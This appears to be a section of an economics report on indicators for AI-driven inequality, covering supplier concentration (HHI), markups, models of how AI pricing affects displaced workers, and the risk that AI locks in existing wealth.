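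The survey takes place every three years, and the 2025 results came out in October 2026. The accounts appear quarterly, but between surveys they rely on estimates of who holds which assets. They show rises in share prices better than they show who has bought or sold.

Barr combined the survey with Forbes magazine's list and roughly estimated that the 400 richest Americans' share of wealth rose from 3% in 2022 to 4% in 2025. Returns on business ownership have increased wealth inequality over decades. Households above the median but outside the richest tenth own only 17% of publicly traded shares by value, so most of them would gain little directly from a boom in AI companies.

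Wealth shares could give an earlier warning than income shares, because stock prices rise when investors expect future profits, but they also give false alarms when investors are wrong. Under Song's rule, a fall in total spending on AI could be an early sign that landowners are gaining.

### Can AI suppliers raise prices again?

The usual measure of supplier concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, square each supplier's percentage of sales and add up the results:

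HHI = Σ (market share)²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. For four suppliers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. A single supplier with the whole market gives the maximum of 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

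To see what the number means for prices, we can use a model from Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*. The markup is the price minus the cost of serving one more customer, divided by that cost. If identical suppliers compete by choosing how much to sell, and buyers use about 3% more when the price falls by 1%, the long-run results are:

| Suppliers | HHI | Markup | Price of a service that costs $20 |
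|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | $30.00 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 20% | $24.00 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 9% | $21.82 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3% | $20.69 |

With four suppliers, the market counts as highly concentrated, but customers pay only 9% above cost. Most of the damage comes from losing the last one or two competitors.

The HHI depends on whether market shares are measured in tokens or spending. Open models account for a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter, but they would account for only about 3% of spending if they all cost 90% less than closed models. An HHI based on spending would barely reflect open models, even though customers could switch to them if closed models became more expensive.

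Measured concentration depends on the stage of production. Suppose that ten companies each sell a tenth of all AI tax software. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for the software is then 1,000. Seven of the companies rent their model from one AI company and three from another, so the HHI for models is 5,800. If both AI companies use the same maker's chips, the HHI for chips is 10,000. The chip maker could raise everyone's costs even though the software market looks competitive.

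*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) warns of bottlenecks such as Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, the small number of companies that make the leading models, and data that only established companies can use. Distribution can be a bottleneck too, because a company that controls a phone's operating system can favour its own assistant over a better one. Citing research by Korinek and Vipra, Barr adds that AI has large economies of scale and that companies can use it to develop better AI, which may keep the leaders ahead. But Barr also describes a scenario in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity that everyone can use.

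A natural indicator for computing power is the share of AI chips that the largest few companies control. Official statistics don't provide it, and measuring ownership alone would not be enough, because an AI company that rents all its chips from a competitor has computing power only until the contract ends. The indicator should count the chips each company has the right to use over the next two or three years.

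Markups are closer to the actual harm, but they are hard to observe because companies rarely publish what an answer costs them. A company can charge twice what an answer costs and still lose money because of what it spends developing new models, so losses don't prove that markups are low. Markups can also rise while prices fall. Suppose a service costs $20 to provide and sells for $30. If its cost falls by 80% to $4 and its price by half to $15, the markup rises from 50% to 275%.

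The most practical early sign is the difference between changes in the price of AI answers and changes in the cost of the computing used to produce them. A statistician could collect data on both the price and the cost every month.

### Does market power protect workers?

Lehr and Restrepo argue that a dominant AI supplier already slows the harm to workers, at consumers' expense. Suppose an hour of an accountant's work costs $40 and AI can do the same work for $20. With strong competition, the price would fall to $20, and so would accountants' hourly pay. A monopolist would at first charge $26.40, because a 32% markup maximizes its profit in the model, and accountants would also earn $26.40.

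This protection is expensive for customers. At $26.40, they buy about 3.5 hours of work for every hour they bought before. They pay $6.40 more than the competitive price of $20 for each of those hours, or about $22 in total. Human accountants receive $6.40 of this, and the supplier gets the rest. Customers also miss out on the 4.5 additional hours they would have bought at $20.

The protection reaches fewer people over time. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4% of the affected workers move to other jobs each year. As they leave, the supplier faces less competition, and its markup rises towards 50%.

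Lehr and Restrepo therefore oppose taxing AI to protect jobs when suppliers have a lot of market power, because the tax would raise a price that is already too high. They calculated the best price for AI that could replace each of 525 US occupations. A government that gave equal weight to welfare and stable wages would at first want a markup of 7% on AI that replaces the lowest-paid jobs and less than 1% for the highest-paid, falling to zero later. The markups are this low partly because low-paid workers often don't live in poor households, a mismatch that Dube corrected for. Cashiers, for example, come on average from households at the 42nd percentile of income.

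The conclusion changes if suppliers already compete strongly. Prices are then close to cost, so customers have little left to gain from price cuts, and the effects on workers matter more. A low HHI can therefore indicate possible harm to workers even when customers benefit from low prices.

These results come from a model in which AI and human work are interchangeable and the price of AI work sets the pay for human work. The markups are calculations, not observations of what AI companies charge. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

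### Displaced workers could lose twice

Athey and Scott Morton describe conditions in which higher AI prices hurt displaced workers instead of protecting them. Workers first lose pay when cheap AI arrives, and lose again when its supplier raises the price. One of their numerical examples shows how this can happen. A firm can choose between three methods, which need these amounts for each unit of output:

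| Method | Skilled labour | Unskilled labour | AI | Cheapest when AI costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 | More than 0.333 |
| Some AI | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.276 to 0.333 |
| Heavy AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.50 | Less than 0.276 |

The last column assumes that both kinds of labour cost 1. Suppose AI becomes available at a price of 0.25. The firm switches to the heavy-AI method and needs less than half as much unskilled labour as before. If the supplier then raises the price to 0.30, the firm switches to the method with some AI. It hires more skilled workers but needs even less unskilled labour, and its cost per unit rises by 7%.

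Even if firms haven't changed how they work, a rise in the price of AI may not bring jobs back. A tax office that has replaced clerks costing $30 an hour with AI costing $10 will keep the AI if the AI's price rises to $25. The clerks stay unemployed or take worse jobs, and now pay more for tax advice. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist would typically raise its price to just below the level at which firms would return to human workers.

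The two papers make different assumptions about whether firms rehire displaced workers when AI gets more expensive. Lehr and Restrepo's assumption is plausible for freelance work, where a client can choose between a person and AI for each job. Athey and Scott Morton's assumption fits firms that have reorganized around AI and closed a department. Neither paper tests its assumption against a real increase in AI prices. When prices do rise, economists should track hiring and pay in the affected jobs.

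Athey and Scott Morton also treat AI as an import, so the supplier's profits leave the country. They suggest this may be a useful approximation even for a country with its own AI companies, if few households share in the profits. AI could then make a country poorer overall. The warning sign is falling pay in jobs exposed to AI, combined with prices that do not fall and growing payments to AI suppliers.

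Indicators must also include every kind of fee. Suppose a firm pays $200 for access to a model and $1,000 for the tokens it uses. If a regulator caps token prices at half their current level, the supplier can raise the access fee to $700 and still collect $1,200, even though an index of token prices would show a 50% fall.

### Could AI lock in today's wealth?

Some writers on AI fear a more lasting harm, in which the people who are rich when AI becomes able to do nearly all work stay rich and powerful indefinitely. They argue that ordinary people have influence because others need their work. Employers must pay them, strikes can stop an industry, and governments have had good reason to fund schools and hospitals because skilled, healthy workers make a country stronger. If AI does the work, ordinary people lose this source of influence.

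Money would also buy more. Today, a rich company can fail because it can't find or keep talented people, and a poor start-up can beat it. A company that could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer would no longer have this problem. People without money would have little chance of overtaking those who have it. Governments could still pay everyone a basic income, but this would depend on the goodwill of people who no longer needed the recipients. Past falls in inequality give little reason for optimism, since the largest came mostly from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and epidemics.

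The main reply is that people can vote whether or not they have a job. Voters who own few shares would greatly outnumber those who own many, and could vote to tax them. Defenders answer that rich owners may gain control of political institutions first, and that governments competing with each other may prefer to spend money on AI. Both are possible, so the outcome may depend on which laws are in place before workers lose their bargaining power.

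Another reply is that AI could make it easier for newcomers to catch up. Barr suggests that people with a good idea but no training in finance or accounting may find it easier to start a business. This weakens the argument as long as human judgement remains valuable. The reply is weaker if AI can also run the business, because an investor could then start hundreds of businesses without human founders.

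The argument also assumes that AI replaces nearly all paid work. In July 2026, Barr saw little evidence of job losses across the economy but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs. Current data therefore cannot show whether the argument is right, but they could show whether the conditions it assumes are developing.

One possible indicator is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on pay. If it falls, governments depend less on workers for revenue. But it would also fall if voters succeeded in taxing owners more heavily, which is the remedy for harmful concentration. To help distinguish the two cases, statisticians would have to publish the share alongside the average tax rate on income from capital.

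Another indicator is the share of all lobbying spending that comes from the ten largest spenders. US lobbyists file reports every quarter, so the data are available quickly, but companies can move money to groups that don't have to name their donors. A third is the chance that a household in the richest 1% is still there ten years later. This is close to what the argument predicts and hard to manipulate, but it comes far too late for an early warning. None of the three has an established threshold for harm.

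### Existing dashboards and their track record

Several organizations already publish some of what a government would need. The Federal Reserve covers wealth and financial strain, and Barr cites one of its research notes on monitoring AI adoption. Blanchet and colleagues provide monthly estimates of income by group, and Britain's ONS provides inflation by group. Barr also cites Anthropic's Economic Index and its research on AI's effects on jobs. A company can see how people use its own product in more detail than any survey can provide, but it has an interest in the results.

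These sources mostly cover households and jobs. They largely omit AI suppliers' markups and who controls computing power, so a government would have least information about the suppliers' ability to raise prices. The dashboards also use different groups and dates, so a user can't match the tenants in one to their pay in another to see whether the same people are losing on both.

The indicators have very different track records:

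- The gap between group indexes has more than two decades of US data behind it. The running-total alarm would have worked on Jaravel's figures and stayed silent on Gindelsky and Martin's.
- The labour share and top wealth shares have records going back to the 1940s or earlier. The labour share fell for two decades before generative AI, so a low reading cannot identify AI as the cause.
- Competition authorities have used the HHI for decades to decide which mergers to examine. That experience comes from other industries and does not show that the HHI can predict higher AI prices.
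- The ratio of land to AI prices, AI markups, control of computing power and the political indicators are untested as warnings of AI-related harm.

Earlier technologies could provide some of the missing tests. Cloud computing, search advertising and ride-hailing all had periods of low prices and growing concentration. Economists could calculate the HHI and markups using only the data available at the time, and check whether these measures rose before customers started paying more. They should include markets where prices stayed low, so that they can count the false alarms.
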